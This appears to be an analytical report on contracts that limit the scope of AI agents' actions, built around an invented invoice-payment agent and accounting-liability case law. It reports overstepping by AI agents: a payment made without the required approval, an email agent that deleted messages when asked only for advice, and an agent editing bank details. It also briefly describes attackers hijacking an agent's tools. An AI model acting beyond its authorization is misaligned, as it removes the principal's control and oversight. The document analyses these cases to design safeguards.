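# Contracts that limit what AI agents may do instead of guaranteeing their results

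## What does it mean to contract for an AI agent's scope of action?

An AI agent is software that uses a large language model to carry out a task in many steps, acting on other software as it goes. Agents now write code, answer customers' enquiries and run payrolls. A company that supplies an agent can promise good results, as a machine builder promises an output rate, or it can promise only that the agent will keep to certain tools, data and actions, whatever the results. The second kind of contract limits the agent's scope of action. How far such contracts can govern agents depends on how many of their requirements people can write as limits.

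### Agents, tools and parties

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, describes agents by their common features: they plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) counts a system as an agent only if it runs in a loop, in which the model plans, surrounding software turns the plan into an action, and the outcome goes back to the model as new input. The specimen definition in Vorys' *Agentic AI*, a drafting note from a US law firm, is broader and includes software that only recommends actions, so a contract may class as an agent something that an engineer would not.

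An agent interacts with the world through tools. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe these as functions that either gather information, such as reading an email, or have side effects, such as making a bank transfer. According to *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, a developer first lists the tools and the inputs each one takes. The model produces a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs, for example to pay $1,150 to supplier 318. Ordinary code, not the model, runs the operation and returns the result, and the model then makes another request or stops.

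When an agent requests a payment, no money has moved yet. A monitor, which is software that receives each proposed action before it takes effect, can still allow the payment, block it or hold it for a person to review. Developers can add a monitor for most tools because their own code runs the operation. But Anthropic runs a few tools, including web search, on its own servers, and the developer usually sees those calls only after they have finished, when it is too late to block them.

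Several firms may be involved with one agent. IMDA's framework describes a chain from the model's developer, through platform and system providers, to the organisation that deploys the agent and the people who use it. One firm can fill several of these roles. The two that matter most for a contract are the provider, which supplies the agent, and the customer, which is the firm or person on whose behalf it acts. A third party is anyone else who is affected by the agent's actions but hasn't signed the contract, such as a supplier waiting to be paid.

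An AI agent does not sign the contract, so any promise about its conduct has to come from the provider. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of US law, defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on behalf of another and under the other's control. A legal agent in this sense is a person or a firm, so software does not qualify.

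According to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), computer science and law both have robust ideas about how to make an agent do what its principal (the party it acts for) wants and no more. Computer science has much less to offer on loyalty and on third parties, which are central to agency law. A contract between provider and customer can easily neglect third parties too, since they have no say in the terms, as when a supplier goes unpaid.

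### Three kinds of promise

Suppose a manufacturer takes on a provider's agent to pay its suppliers. The provider might make a result promise, that the work will reach a stated quality or outcome:

> The Provider warrants that the Agent will pay at least 99.5 percent of valid invoices in the correct amount and by the due date.

It might make a care promise, to work with the skill and care of a reasonable practitioner, whatever the result:

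> The Provider will configure, test and maintain the Agent with the skill and care of a reasonable provider of invoice-payment services.

Or it might make a scope promise, that the agent will stay within its scope declaration. That is the written list of the tools, data and actions the agent may use, with limits and approval rules:

> The Provider warrants that the Agent will take no action outside the Scope Declaration in Schedule A.

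A contract can include promises about results, care and scope. For results, Vorys suggests a measure of the accuracy of invoice charges; for care, a "good and workmanlike" warranty extended from human staff to AI agents; and for scope, a commitment on monetary limits, data access and approvals. Lawyers and accountants already combine scope with care in engagement letters, which state the services they will and will not provide.

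The distinction between promising a result and promising care is established. Article 5.1.4 of the UNIDROIT Principles, a set of model rules for international commercial contracts reproduced in UNILEX's *Selected Bibliography by Article*, separates a duty to achieve a specific result from a duty of best efforts, which requires the efforts a reasonable person would make in the same circumstances. A promise about an agent's scope does not fit neatly into either category. It is as strict as a promise of a result, because the provider is in breach once the agent pays $6,000 without a required approval, however carefully the provider built it. But it guarantees only that certain events will not happen, so an agent that never pays anyone complies fully. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own software for restricting tool calls, which stops unauthorized calls but does nothing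 about an agent that an attacker has persuaded to stop working.

Drafters can also weaken a scope promise until it resembles a care promise. The sample clause from Vorys commits the provider to configure and operate its service so that the agent cannot "knowingly" exceed its limits, but it is unclear what it would mean for software to do so knowingly.

Article 5.1.5 of the same Principles, also in UNILEX, lists factors for deciding whether a party owes a result or only its best efforts. They include the contract's wording and price, the risk normally involved in achieving the result, and the other party's ability to influence performance. The last two count against guaranteeing that invoices will be paid correctly, because correct payment depends on documents that suppliers write and on a supplier list that the customer keeps. But a provider that runs the payment software can keep to a $5,000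 payment limit without anyone's help.

Customers will still want results. Faegre Drinker's *Moving from generative AI to AI agents* treats an agent's output as the successful and accurate completion of a process, and suggests that a provider can stay responsible for quality if it sells a service and runs the agent itself. Bristows, a UK law firm, finds ordinary software warranties hard to apply to a system that may respond differently to the same input, and would instead define which kinds of action are within the intended scope. But its *Spotlight on agentic AI liability* also advises customers to push for agreed outcomes as a basis for warranties or payment, or at least for a defined scope of expected behaviour.

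### The invoice agent

The manufacturer's agent is an invented one. Its scope declaration reads as follows:

1. The agent may read invoices, purchase orders and the supplier list.
2. The agent may pay suppliers on the list, up to $5,000 per payment and $50,000 per day.
3. Above either limit, the agent needs a person's approval before it pays.
4. The agent may not change bank details or write to anyone outside the company.
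5. The agent may use supplier data only to pay invoices.

Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, uses a credential to limit what its payroll agent can do. According to IMDA, the company's human resources director issues the credential before each monthly cycle. It specifies which employee records the agent can access, which expense claims qualify and the maximum bank transfer.

The invoice agent's daily limit is a running total, so after ten payments of $5,000 in a day, the eleventh needs approval even if it is for $40. Item 5 limits the purposes for which the agent may use the information that item 1 lets it access. The American Law Institute's text similarly bars legal agents from using a principal's confidential information for their own purposes or a third party's. Item 5 is stricter because it would also stop the agent from searching the supplier list for overpriced contracts,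 even though the manufacturer would benefit.

Suppose a listed supplier bills $7,200 for parts that the manufacturer ordered and received. The agent reads the invoice correctly, matches it to the purchase order and pays $7,200 into the right account on the due date, without asking anyone. The manufacturer got the payment it wanted, but the provider has broken its scope promise, because item 3 required approval.

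Suppose instead that the agent transposes two digits and pays $2,700. The supplier is on the list, the amount is under $5,000, the day's total is low, and the agent used the data to pay an invoice. The agent has kept to every item of the declaration, but it has underpaid the supplier by $4,500. Neither payment shows whether the provider kept a care promise, which depends on how the provider built and tested the agent. Even a careful provider's agent may still misread a smudged scan.

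IMDA calls the first kind of failure an unauthorised action and includes skipped approvals in that category. A wrong amount would be what it calls an erroneous action. A drafter might try to catch the $2,700 payment by applying the limit to the invoice total instead of the payment. The payment would then need approval, but a monitor could only know that by reading the invoice correctly, which the agent failed to do.

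The $7,200 payment can be objectionable even if it was correct. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, argue that an overstep, an action outside what the agent was authorized to do, is a failure whether or not it causes harm. In their example, a woman asks an agent which emails she could archive or delete, and finds that it has already deleted a handful. The emails were all promotions and she lost nothing that mattered, but she lost some control over her mailbox, and in a professional setting she might have to answer for what the agent did.

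The manufacturer has a simpler reason for requiring approval of large payments under item 3. The person who approves them may know something that is not on the invoice, such as that the parts failed inspection that morning. An agent that skips the approval removes the chance to use such knowledge, even if the payment turns out to be right.

### Contract, instructions and technical permissions

The scope declaration is part of a contract. The agent also works from instructions in ordinary language, which include standing orders from the provider and requests that the customer's staff type in. Its technical permissions are whatever its credentials and software let it do. These three can easily conflict, though people often talk about them as if they were one thing.

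Item 4, for example, bars the invoice agent from changing suppliers' bank details. Its standing instructions might include "keep supplier records up to date", which a model could reasonably read as covering account numbers. Its login to the accounting system may also let it edit any supplier field, because whoever set it up copied a clerk's account. If an invoice arrives with a note that the supplier has moved to a new bank and the agent edits the record, the provider is in breach of contract, even though the software allowed the change and it arguably fell within the instructions.

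Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent's ability to delete files does not amount to permission to do so. IMDA blurs this distinction slightly by offering "authority" and "capabilities" as alternative names for the range of actions that an agent's tools and permissions make possible. That is sensible as an engineering goal, since IMDA wants organisations to give an agent only the access its task needs, and ability and permission would then coincide. But in a dispute over whether an agent overstepped, treating the two as the same would concede that the agent was permitted to do whatever it was able to do.

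Overly broad permissions are a familiar danger. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published by the Australian Signals Directorate with cyber agencies from four other countries, describes a scenario in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract files to reduce friction. An attacker who compromises one low-risk tool in the agent's workflow inherits all of that access, and can alter contracts and approve payments without triggering alerts. The law firm Bristows advises the parties to agree in advance who is responsible when a system acts within its technical permissions but outside the customer's intended scope. Buddle Findlay, also a law firm, adds that system-level and contractual limits need to work together.

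Instructions can be narrower than the contract. For example, a manager might tell the invoice agent to hold all payments to one supplier during a dispute, and the agent might pay that supplier's $800 invoice anyway. A legal agent who did this would clearly be in breach, because the American Law Institute's text requires legal agents to follow the principal's lawful instructions and to act only within their actual authority. That authority depends on what the legal agent reasonably believes the principal wants, so an order to hold payment immediately narrows it. The same order does not narrow a written scope declaration unless the declaration makes later instructions binding. Without such a term, the provider has kept its scope promise despite the payment.

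A customer's instructions can also go beyond the declared scope. If an employee asks the agent to email a supplier about a missing invoice number and it does, the agent has broken item 4 at the customer's own request. Whether that counts against the provider depends on who has the power to change the declaration, so a sensible contract would name that person.

IMDA advises enforcing limits in software where possible, by blocking a tool instead of telling the agent not to use it. This makes the agent's technical permissions match the contract, but only for limits that can be expressed in software.

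### What a scope declaration has to prove

How much a scope promise is worth depends on which breaches software can detect mechanically and which customer or third-party interests no scope declaration covers.

Some of the invoice agent's limits look easy to check. Software can compare a payment with $5,000, add up the day's payments and look for a recorded approval. Item 5 looks much harder, because a log can show that the agent opened the supplier list but not why. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of a request to send money, which is proper if the user asked for a refund but theft if she asked for a summary of her inbox. They can tell the two apart by deriving rules from the user's task, but they concede that some properties are hard to specify exactly, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document.

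An agent that uses only permitted tools and pays only permitted amounts could still pay large suppliers early and small ones weeks late. Better monitoring would not help the small suppliers, because there would be no breach to detect.

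## Why do professionals agree on scope and care rather than results?

When a client hires an architect, an accountant or a lawyer, courts read a promise of care into the engagement even if nobody wrote one down, but they rarely read in a promise of results. In *Coombs v. Beede* (1896), a dispute over an architect's fee, Maine's highest court put architects on the same footing as lawyers and physicians. The court said that an architect who accepts a job implies that he has ordinary skill and will use it without neglect, but that his undertaking "does not imply or warrant a satisfactory result". The New York Supreme Court (1965), a trial court despite its name, treated it as settled across the country that accountants guarantee reasonable competence, and not even the best professional judgment.

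The usual justification is that good work can fail. One side's lawyer will lose a trial however well both prepare. An architect depends on the builder and the ground, and an accountant works from books that the client keeps. The Minnesota Supreme Court made a similar argument in *City of Mounds View v. Walijarvi* (1978), after water got into the basement of a city building. It reasoned that professionals have to allow for things they can't measure exactly, so some error is unavoidable and clients cannot fairly demand perfection.

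Agreeing on care rather than results makes it harder for clients to prove a claim when something goes wrong. An owner can easily show that a basement is wet, but proving that the architect was careless generally requires another architect to testify about what a competent one would have done.

Courts will hold professionals to a result they have promised. The Danish contractor MT Højgaard designed and built the foundations of two offshore wind farms in the Solway Firth, following the recognised international standard. The standard contained an error that overstated the strength of a joint about tenfold. The foundations soon began to fail, and the repairs cost about €26 million. The trial judge accepted that the company had used reasonable skill and care, but one paragraph of the technical requirements called for a design that would ensure a life of 20 years, and in 2017 the UK Supreme Court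 held the company to it.

Insurance gives professionals another reason to avoid such promises. Professional liability policies cover negligence, but they commonly exclude express warranties, guarantees and any other liability that exists only because the professional agreed to it in a contract. An insurer with claims data on thousands of architects can estimate how often competent ones make mistakes. It has no comparable way to estimate what one architect will promise to win a client, and if it covered those promises, she could make generous ones at its expense. An architect who guarantees a dry basement may therefore have to pay for repairs herself if it gets damp. A provider that guaranteed 99.5 percent of the invoice agent's payments might also be uninsured for that guarantee, depending on how insurers write policies for AI agents.

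A promise to take care doesn't specify what work the professional must do carefully. Someone who copies figures accurately has done careful bookkeeping but hasn't audited them. In the best-known American case on this point, an accounting firm and its client disagreed about whether the client had hired the firm to keep its books or to audit them.

### 1136 Tenants' Corp. v. Max Rothenberg

1136 Tenants' Corporation was a cooperative, a company through which residents own their apartment building. An outside manager, Jerome Riker, ran the building. According to Chesarek's *A Basis for Evaluating the Consequences of the 1136 Tenants Case* (1975), Riker hired the accounting firm Max Rothenberg & Co. in August 1963 for $600 a year. The agreement was oral, and only Riker and Max Rothenberg himself took part in the conversations.

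Riker was stealing from the building. He reported unpaid bills as paid and mixed the cooperative's money with that of other buildings he managed. The accountants turned his figures into financial statements and told shareholders that the cooperative had paid mortgage interest and taxes that were in fact long overdue. The theft came to light in March 1965. Riker pleaded guilty to embezzling about $130,000, and the cooperative sued the accountants for failing to catch him.

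The firm replied that it had agreed only to "write-up" work, which means arranging a client's figures into proper accounts without checking them. It had some good evidence. Its covering letters to the cooperative included the sentence "No independent verifications were undertaken thereon", and the directors and shareholders had accepted the statements without comment. The fee was also very low for an audit, and the previous accountants had charged the same.

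But the firm's invoices and the income statement it had prepared both recorded a charge for an audit. It had left its disclaimer off the annual reports that shareholders used for their tax returns. Worst of all, its working papers included a page headed "Missing Invoices", which listed more than $44,000 of bills that Riker had supposedly paid. The accountants had not pursued the matter or told the owners.

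The firm asked for a dismissal without a trial, and the New York Appellate Division (1967) refused by three votes to two. The majority thought that a trial court should hear evidence about what the parties had agreed. It added that the firm might be liable even on its own account of the job. Even if the firm had "acted as but a robot, merely doing copy work", it might still have had a duty to tell the cooperative if its employee knew of the wrongdoing or if suspicious actions came to its attention. The majority also noted that the firm kept the books for all of Riker's cooperatives, which might have made the firm wonder whether Riker was using it to hide his thefts.

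Riker had testified before the trial that he did not hire the firm to do an audit, but at the trial he said that he had. One of the firm's senior partners was unsure what the firm had been hired to do. The judge, who sat without a jury, found for the cooperative and awarded it $174,066.93. Chesarek reports that the judge went further than he needed to by declaring that even write-up work requires some auditing and that the firm had a duty to detect theft.

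The appeal court upheld the award in 1971, four to one, on narrower reasoning. It agreed that the firm had taken on an audit and had done it badly. It also held that an accountant hired only for write-up work who noticed that material invoices were missing "had a duty to at least inform plaintiff of this" (quoted in Love, *Plain Paper Financial Statements Made Not So Plain*). The dissenting judge, Justice Steuer, thought it hardly credible that an embezzler would hire someone for an audit that would expose him. He argued that making the firm act on its suspicions would stretch its job "from bookkeeping to criminal detection". He noted that the judgment with interest came to $237,278.83, or about 395 years of fees. The state's highest court affirmed the decision in 1972 without an opinion.

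Steuer's point about the embezzler is good, and it makes the finding that Riker ordered an audit look doubtful. It answers the missing invoices less convincingly. The accountants had already found that problem and written it down, so nobody was asking them to investigate, only to pass on a page from their own file.

### How engagement letters spread

American accountants were alarmed, mainly because the trial judge had set a higher standard than their profession did. Their national institute, the AICPA, had filed briefs in both appeals explaining the difference between audited and unaudited statements, without success. It then set up a task force, which produced a guide for accountants who prepare unaudited statements.

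The guide recommended that an accountant first talk to the client about what the statements were for, since some clients did not know that an audit differed from other accounting work. One of the cooperative's directors had testified that he expected an audit because he had heard the word in a discussion. The accountant should then write an engagement letter stating that the work was not an audit and was not intended to detect fraud.

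Accounting firms were slow to adopt engagement letters. Chesarek cites a 1972 survey in which only 11 percent of responding firms always used them and 48 percent never did. Firms that knew the case were more likely to use them, but 52 percent of those very familiar with it still used them only some of the time. Firms worried about offending old clients. Contracts for AI agents may also have gaps if parties that trust each other skip the tedious part.

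The profession then issued stricter standards, including one in December 1978 that Love traces to the Rothenberg case and to research on how readers understood unaudited statements. It required accountants who reported on a private company's unaudited statements to describe the procedures they had applied and how much assurance, if any, they gave. Will, in *SSARS No. 21 Risk Management and Implementation Issues*, explains that a 2014 revision required both the accountant and the client to sign the letter. Plain bookkeeping still doesn't require a letter, but Will, who writes for an insurer of accountants, recommends one that lists the services the firm will not perform.

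Will writes that the court found the firm liable for failing to ask about the missing invoices, and that without an engagement letter the firm could not convince the court that it hadn't been hired to audit. A letter might have settled what the firm had agreed to do, but the page of missing invoices would still have existed.

Even on the scope of the work, a letter helps only if the firm keeps to it. Love warns that an accountant who runs checks beyond those agreed may have to meet the standard for a more thorough service, as the Rothenberg firm did after its time records showed that it had examined bank statements. This discourages accountants from running extra checks that might protect the client.

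### What a letter excuses

A clear engagement letter can end a case early. In *Channel Fabrics, Inc. v Skwiersky, Alpert & Bressler LLP* (New York Supreme Court, 2022), a company blamed the failure of its business on its accountants, who had not noticed that its accounts overstated what customers owed. The accounting firm had agreed to a "review", which consists mainly of questioning management and analysing the figures it supplies. According to the court, the firm's engagement letters had warned that the company could not rely on the firm to identify misstatements or wrongdoing. The company's chief executive had also signed letters taking responsibility for the financial statements.

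Channel argued that a comparison with earlier years would have exposed the error. The judge dismissed the claim, saying that the company was asking for verification the firm had never agreed to do. The New York Appellate Division unanimously affirmed the dismissal in *Channel Fabrics, Inc. v Skwiersky, Alpert & Bressler LLP* (2023), reasoning that an engagement letter sets the scope of an accountant's work.

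Channel also could not identify the specific procedures that the firm should have performed, and the trial judge found its theory of how the error caused its losses speculative. The judge still recognized a duty of care within the limited job. An accountant who becomes aware that information is wrong or incomplete has to follow it up, regardless of what the letter leaves out. Channel did not allege that its accountants had noticed any such problem.

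New York Business Divorce (2024), a legal blog, describes the family dispute behind *1650 Broadway v. Sturm* (2024). Ellen Sturm, a founder of the Stardust Diner in Manhattan, alleged that her son Kenneth had taken nearly $12 million from the business in "loans" to himself, and had forged her signature on some of them. One accounting firm worked for the diner, the family members and their trusts. She alleged that the firm knew about the loans and sent the diner's financial statements only to Kenneth.

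The firm argued that it had agreed to prepare statements and tax returns, not to investigate Kenneth. The trial judge accepted this, but the appeal court reinstated the claims. Citing the Rothenberg case, it held that an agreement to perform unaudited services "does not shield an accountant from liability", and that the accountant must still act as a reasonable accountant would, "which includes reporting fraud that is or should be apparent" (quoted in *Ellen's Stardust, Inc. v Sturm*, New York Supreme Court, 2025). In February 2025 the trial judge followed that ruling and refused to dismiss an amended complaint, even though the financial statements had disclosed the loans and Ellen had later forgiven them. Both courts assumed that her allegations were true, and neither has found that they are.

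The two cases are consistent if what matters is the information the accountants already had. A letter excuses a firm from looking for trouble, but not from reporting trouble it has found. The words "should be apparent" blur this distinction, because saying that an accountant should have seen something is close to saying that they should have looked for it. It is also unclear whom the accountant has to tell. New York Business Divorce points out that the appeal court did not settle whether the firm owed its duty to Ellen, to the diner or to both. This matters because in both this case and the Rothenberg case, the accountants dealt mainly with the person accused of taking the money.

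In *Nichols v. Keller* (1993), a California appeal court held that a lawyer can limit the scope of a job but may still have to alert the client to reasonably apparent legal problems outside it, because a client without legal training is unlikely to spot them. An injured worker had hired lawyers to claim workers' compensation, the no-fault scheme that covers injuries at work. They did not tell him that he might also be able to sue someone other than his employer, and he lost the chance to do so. The court allowed his malpractice claim to proceed.

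New York's highest court was less demanding in *AmBase Corp. v. Davis Polk & Wardwell* (2007). A company hired the law firm to contest a tax bill, and the firm won. The company then sued the firm for not advising it that another business might have been primarily liable for the tax. The court dismissed the claim because the company had hired the firm to litigate the amount of the tax, not to work out who should bear it. An injured worker needs more warning than a corporation does, which probably explains some of the difference between the cases. A small business that buys an invoice agent may need about as much warning as the worker.

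### Agreed-upon procedures

Reviews and audits both require accountants to judge how much to examine. Accountants also sell agreed-upon procedures engagements, which remove most of that judgment. These engagements are the closest professional model for a scope that software could check.

The client and the accountant first agree on a list of procedures, and the client acknowledges that they suit its purpose. Each procedure must be worded so that different accountants would carry it out in the same way. "Compare each payment with the approval log" is acceptable, but "review payments for reasonableness" is not, because two competent accountants could disagree about what is reasonable. The accountant then performs the procedures and reports the findings from each one. The international standard for this work, ISRS 4400, requires findings that someone else could objectively verify. The accountant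 gives no opinion on whether the accounts are sound and leaves readers to draw their own conclusions.

Suppose the manufacturer hires an accountant to check the invoice agent's payments for March, a month in which the agent both paid $7,200 without approval and paid another supplier $2,700 on a $7,200 invoice. The report might include these entries:

| Procedure | Finding |
|---|---|
| Compare the total of the agent's payments with the bank statement. | The totals agree. |
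| For each payment above $5,000, look for an approval recorded before the payment. | Nine payments exceeded $5,000. Eight had an approval. One, for $7,200, had none. |
| Compare each payment with the total on the supplier's invoice. | One payment differed: $2,700 against an invoice for $7,200. |

A monitor could apply the second procedure to every payment before the money moves. The third catches the underpayment, which no item of the scope declaration covers, but only because a person with the invoice can read it correctly. So a fact can be objectively verifiable even if software can't easily establish it. The accountant also checks the payment after it is made, when the manufacturer can correct it but can't prevent it.

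This method can miss problems that the listed procedures don't cover. If nobody thought to include a comparison of suppliers' bank accounts, the accountant can perform every procedure perfectly and still miss a fraud that runs through two suppliers with the same account. The client bears that risk because it agreed to the procedures. But American standards have long required accountants to report matters that come to their attention by other means and significantly contradict what they were examining.

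### Limits on duties and limits on powers

The comparison with engagement letters is seriously flawed because an engagement letter mainly limits what the professional must do, while a scope declaration limits what the agent may do. If Rothenberg's staff had phoned the bank to confirm a balance, they would have gone beyond write-up work, but the cooperative would have had no complaint. The extra work they actually did counted against them only as evidence that they had promised more than write-up work. The invoice agent, however, breaks item 4 of its declaration if it writes to a bank, even if the reply is useful.

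A better match is a power of attorney, a document in which one person authorizes another to act for them, often for particular acts such as selling a house. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, which most American states have adopted, the authorized person needs an express grant for some dangerous acts, including giving away the owner's property and changing the beneficiary of a life insurance policy. Corporate approval limits are closer still. A company may let a purchasing manager sign orders up to $10,000 and require a director's signature above that. The invoice agent's payment limits work the same way. The law of authority governs what an outsider may assume about such limits.

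These arrangements combine a limit, which stops the largest mistakes, with a separate duty that covers how the person acts within it. Someone who holds a power of attorney and sells the house to a friend for half its value has used a power that the owner granted, but the owner can still sue for disloyalty or carelessness. A purchasing manager who places forty foolish $9,000 orders can lose the job even if each order is within the manager's spending limit.

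The difference also affects warnings. A professional with a narrow job is normally free to call someone about a problem, so courts can blame her for staying silent. An agent can warn someone only if its tools allow it to, so a drafter who wants the invoice agent to report suspicious invoices has to instruct it to do so and give it a way to send the message.

Much of the accountants' experience still applies to agents. The parties should write down the scope before work starts, list what it excludes, and have reports sent to at least one person besides the one who signs for the customer. The provider should also describe the product consistently. A firm that advertises "complete accounts payable management" but attaches a declaration covering only payments risks a dispute like the one that followed Rothenberg's invoices for an "audit". Will discourages engagement letters that run indefinitely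 and suggests reminding clients each year of the scope and its limits. The case for renewal is stronger for agents because a provider can replace the underlying model mid-contract.

The duty of care that accompanies a professional's engagement letter carries over less well to software. Channel's accountants could narrow their job because the law still required them to do the remaining work competently. American courts have been reluctant to impose a professional standard on software suppliers. In *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1979), a federal court in New Jersey declined to recognise a tort of "computer malpractice", reasoning that technical complexity and importance to business did not by themselves justify greater liability. So unless the contract also promises care, a customer who accepts a software provider's promise about scope may get less protection than a professional's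 client with an equally narrow engagement letter.

An AI agent also has no licence to lose. Love describes how certified public accountants must pass a difficult examination, gain experience, keep up their training and follow codes of conduct in any service they perform. A state board can suspend or revoke the licence of an accountant who ignores them, and no agreement with a client can waive that. The accountant who found the missing invoices therefore had a personal reason to speak up, even if it was not enough. An agent's provider has money and a reputation at stake, but the customer has to rely on the contract and ordinary law to hold the provider responsible for what the agent does.

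## When does limiting actions work better than paying for results?

A manufacturer buys an invoice agent to get its suppliers paid, so it would rather have a promise about the payments than one about the agent's permissions. Many contracts include neither. Faegre Drinker reports that providers still sell most agents on standard software terms, which typically commit them only to keeping the service available. Mayer Brown's *Contracting for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026) points out that an agent can be available 99.99 percent of the time and still make expensive mistakes. The law firm prefers targets for the work itself, such as 99 percent of invoices processed correctly against the purchase order.

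Some providers advertise more than that. Hyperbots' *Accounts Payable Services in 2025* describes an invoice service, run by software and people, with a contractual guarantee of 100 percent accuracy on every line. The company says its software alone is 99.8 percent accurate per field. If an invoice has 20 fields and errors fall independently, the software would make at least one error on about 4 percent of invoices, so the staff presumably have to catch many errors.

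### Selling agents by the result

Payment by result is most common in customer support, where a provider charges each time its agent settles an enquiry without human help. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* makes the provider's case for this model. Sierra agrees with each customer in advance on what counts as a result and usually charges nothing if the agent fails, which gives it a reason to keep improving the agent. It admits that the model works poorly for some jobs, such as greeting callers and routing them to the right department, and charges for those by the conversation.

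Paying for results is becoming more common. The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reports that OpenAI now offers some major customers this option. *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) cites an investor's survey in which 23 percent of companies building AI products priced by outcome, up from 18 percent six months earlier. Buyers may be less keen. The investment firm Activant Capital cites another survey, in which only 7 percent of enterprises preferred outcome pricing, and quotes a software executive who finds that buyers want predictable bills.

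Charging by result is also a weaker commitment than guaranteeing the result. If a support agent wrongly tells a shopper that she can't return a broken chair, a provider that waives its fee loses a dollar or two, but the retailer may lose her as a customer.

Providers also disagree about what a result is. Zendesk (2026), Fin, HubSpot and Salesforce all sell support agents by the "resolution":

| Provider | Price | What counts as a resolution |
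|---|---|---|
| Zendesk | $1.50 to $2.00 | The conversation stays quiet for 72 hours, and an AI evaluation confirms that the agent dealt with the issue. |
| Fin | $0.99 | The person confirms that the answer helped, or leaves without asking for more help. Silence for 24 hours is enough. |
| HubSpot | $0.50 | The agent gave support, and the conversation did not go to a human within 72 hours. |
| Salesforce | $2.00 | The agent settles the issue alone, and the person neither complains nor asks for a human. |

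The Zendesk prices come from Tutova (2026), *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90% of its*, which also describes a newer Zendesk plan with prices from $0.99. Under that plan, an issue counts even if a human resolved it. Constellation Research gives the Salesforce price in *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing* and expects haggling over definitions. It is already unclear whether Salesforce charges when the person doesn't reply. CX Foundation (2026) reports that Salesforce counts a case only when the person confirms it was resolved, but Salesforce's announcement lists only the responses that cancel the charge and doesn't mention silence.

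Most of these definitions are weakest when the customer stops replying. The Pricing Conundrum's *Outcome-based Pricing in Practice* objects that a shopper who got her refund and a shopper who gave up will both stop writing. Fin confirms that it bills when a frustrated customer leaves, although it cancels the charge if she returns to the same conversation. It doesn't bill if the agent notices her frustration and brings in a human. Zendesk's evaluation of the transcript should catch some of the bad cases, but Zendesk does the evaluation itself and gets paid when it finds that the problem was resolved.

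A provider that controls how results are measured can change the measure. Until May 2026, Zendesk's reported "automated resolution rate" included only verified resolutions, which are the ones it bills. It now also includes "contained" resolutions, in which the agent handled a request without human help but nothing further confirmed that the outcome was satisfactory. If a retailer had 1,000 conversations, with 400 verified resolutions and 200 contained ones, its reported rate would have risen from 40 to 60 percent without any change in the agent's work. Zendesk announced the change and did not start billing for contained resolutions. It also stopped charging for one kind of automatic email reply, which it had counted as a resolution if nobody answered within 72 hours. But a contract that promised a 50 percent "automated resolution rate" would have become much easier to satisfy.

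### What an accuracy target costs to check

Invoices are easier to judge than conversations because there is usually a right amount to pay. Suppose the manufacturer adopts the 99 percent target and has a member of staff check a random sample of 300 payments against the purchase orders and delivery records. If the agent's true error rate is 1 percent, the sample will contain three errors on average, but the number will vary by chance. The standard error, which measures how far a sample's error rate typically strays from the true one, is

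√(0.01 × 0.99 / 300) ≈ 0.0057,

or about 0.57 percentage points. That is too large to distinguish reliably between an agent that gets 1 percent of invoices wrong and one that gets 2 percent wrong. If the contract counts more than three errors as a failure, an agent that exactly meets the target will fail about 35 percent of the time. An agent with twice the permitted error rate will pass about 15 percent of the time.

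A sample of 2,000 reduces the standard error to about 0.22 points. The two agents would then average 20 and 40 errors, and a checker could usually tell them apart. But if each check takes five minutes and staff cost $40 an hour, the larger sample costs about $6,700 and takes one person about four weeks. The smaller one costs $1,000 and takes 25 hours. A manufacturer that receives 2,000 invoices a month and wants a monthly answer would have to check every one, which would use up much of the labour the agent was supposed to save.

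One record can prove a breach of a scope promise. The unapproved $7,200 payment is enough, regardless of how the other payments went. Proving that no breach occurred is harder because every payment must be checked, but software can easily compare each one with $5,000 if the log is complete and unaltered.

This comparison is a little unfair to result promises. One wrong payment would also prove a breach if the provider had promised to get every payment right. The customer needs a large sample only because the contract tolerates some errors, and Mayer Brown says providers generally will not warrant perfection. A provider can promise that no payment will exceed a limit because ordinary code can block any that would.

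### Why contracts leave gaps

Economists call a contract incomplete if it leaves open what the parties must do in some situations. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), by Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, considers two firms that share the use of an asset such as a factory. Listing every use of the asset in advance would be too expensive, so the contract settles some uses and the owner decides the rest. *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988), by Hart and John Moore, examines another source of gaps. Both parties may know what happened but be unable to prove it to a court.

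The 99 percent target has both kinds of gap. If a supplier delivers 90 good brackets and 10 bent ones, the correct payment might be the full price, nine-tenths of it, or nothing until the replacements arrive. The contract probably doesn't cover bent brackets. Even if it does, the warehouse manager may have seen the bent ones and thrown them away without photographing them.

A list of permitted actions rules out anything that isn't on it, including options nobody foresaw. If the manufacturer's bank introduces a way to borrow against unpaid invoices, the invoice agent may not use it unless the manufacturer adds it to the list. The manufacturer therefore keeps the kind of control that Grossman and Hart gave to an owner. If the contract lists forbidden actions instead, the agent may do anything new until somebody forbids it. Even a list of permitted actions doesn't fully specify how the agent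 should use each permission, so "may pay suppliers on the list" doesn't settle what to do about the brackets.

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield applied this theory to AI. They compared an AI system's reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour during training, to an incomplete contract. In one example, a robot earns reward for carrying boxes across a room, and a vase stands in its path. The reward doesn't account for the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker whose contract mentioned only boxes would walk around the vase, because she knows her employer would object and that custom and law would support him.

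Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that AI systems need a way to fill gaps as people do, by drawing on the norms of their society. A list of permitted tools is also an incomplete contract, which is a reason not to rely on scope promises alone. An agent built on a language model is probably better placed to fill gaps than their robot, because its training text contains a lot about what employers expect. But the customer can't easily check in advance how well it will fill a particular gap.

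### Payment for one task among several

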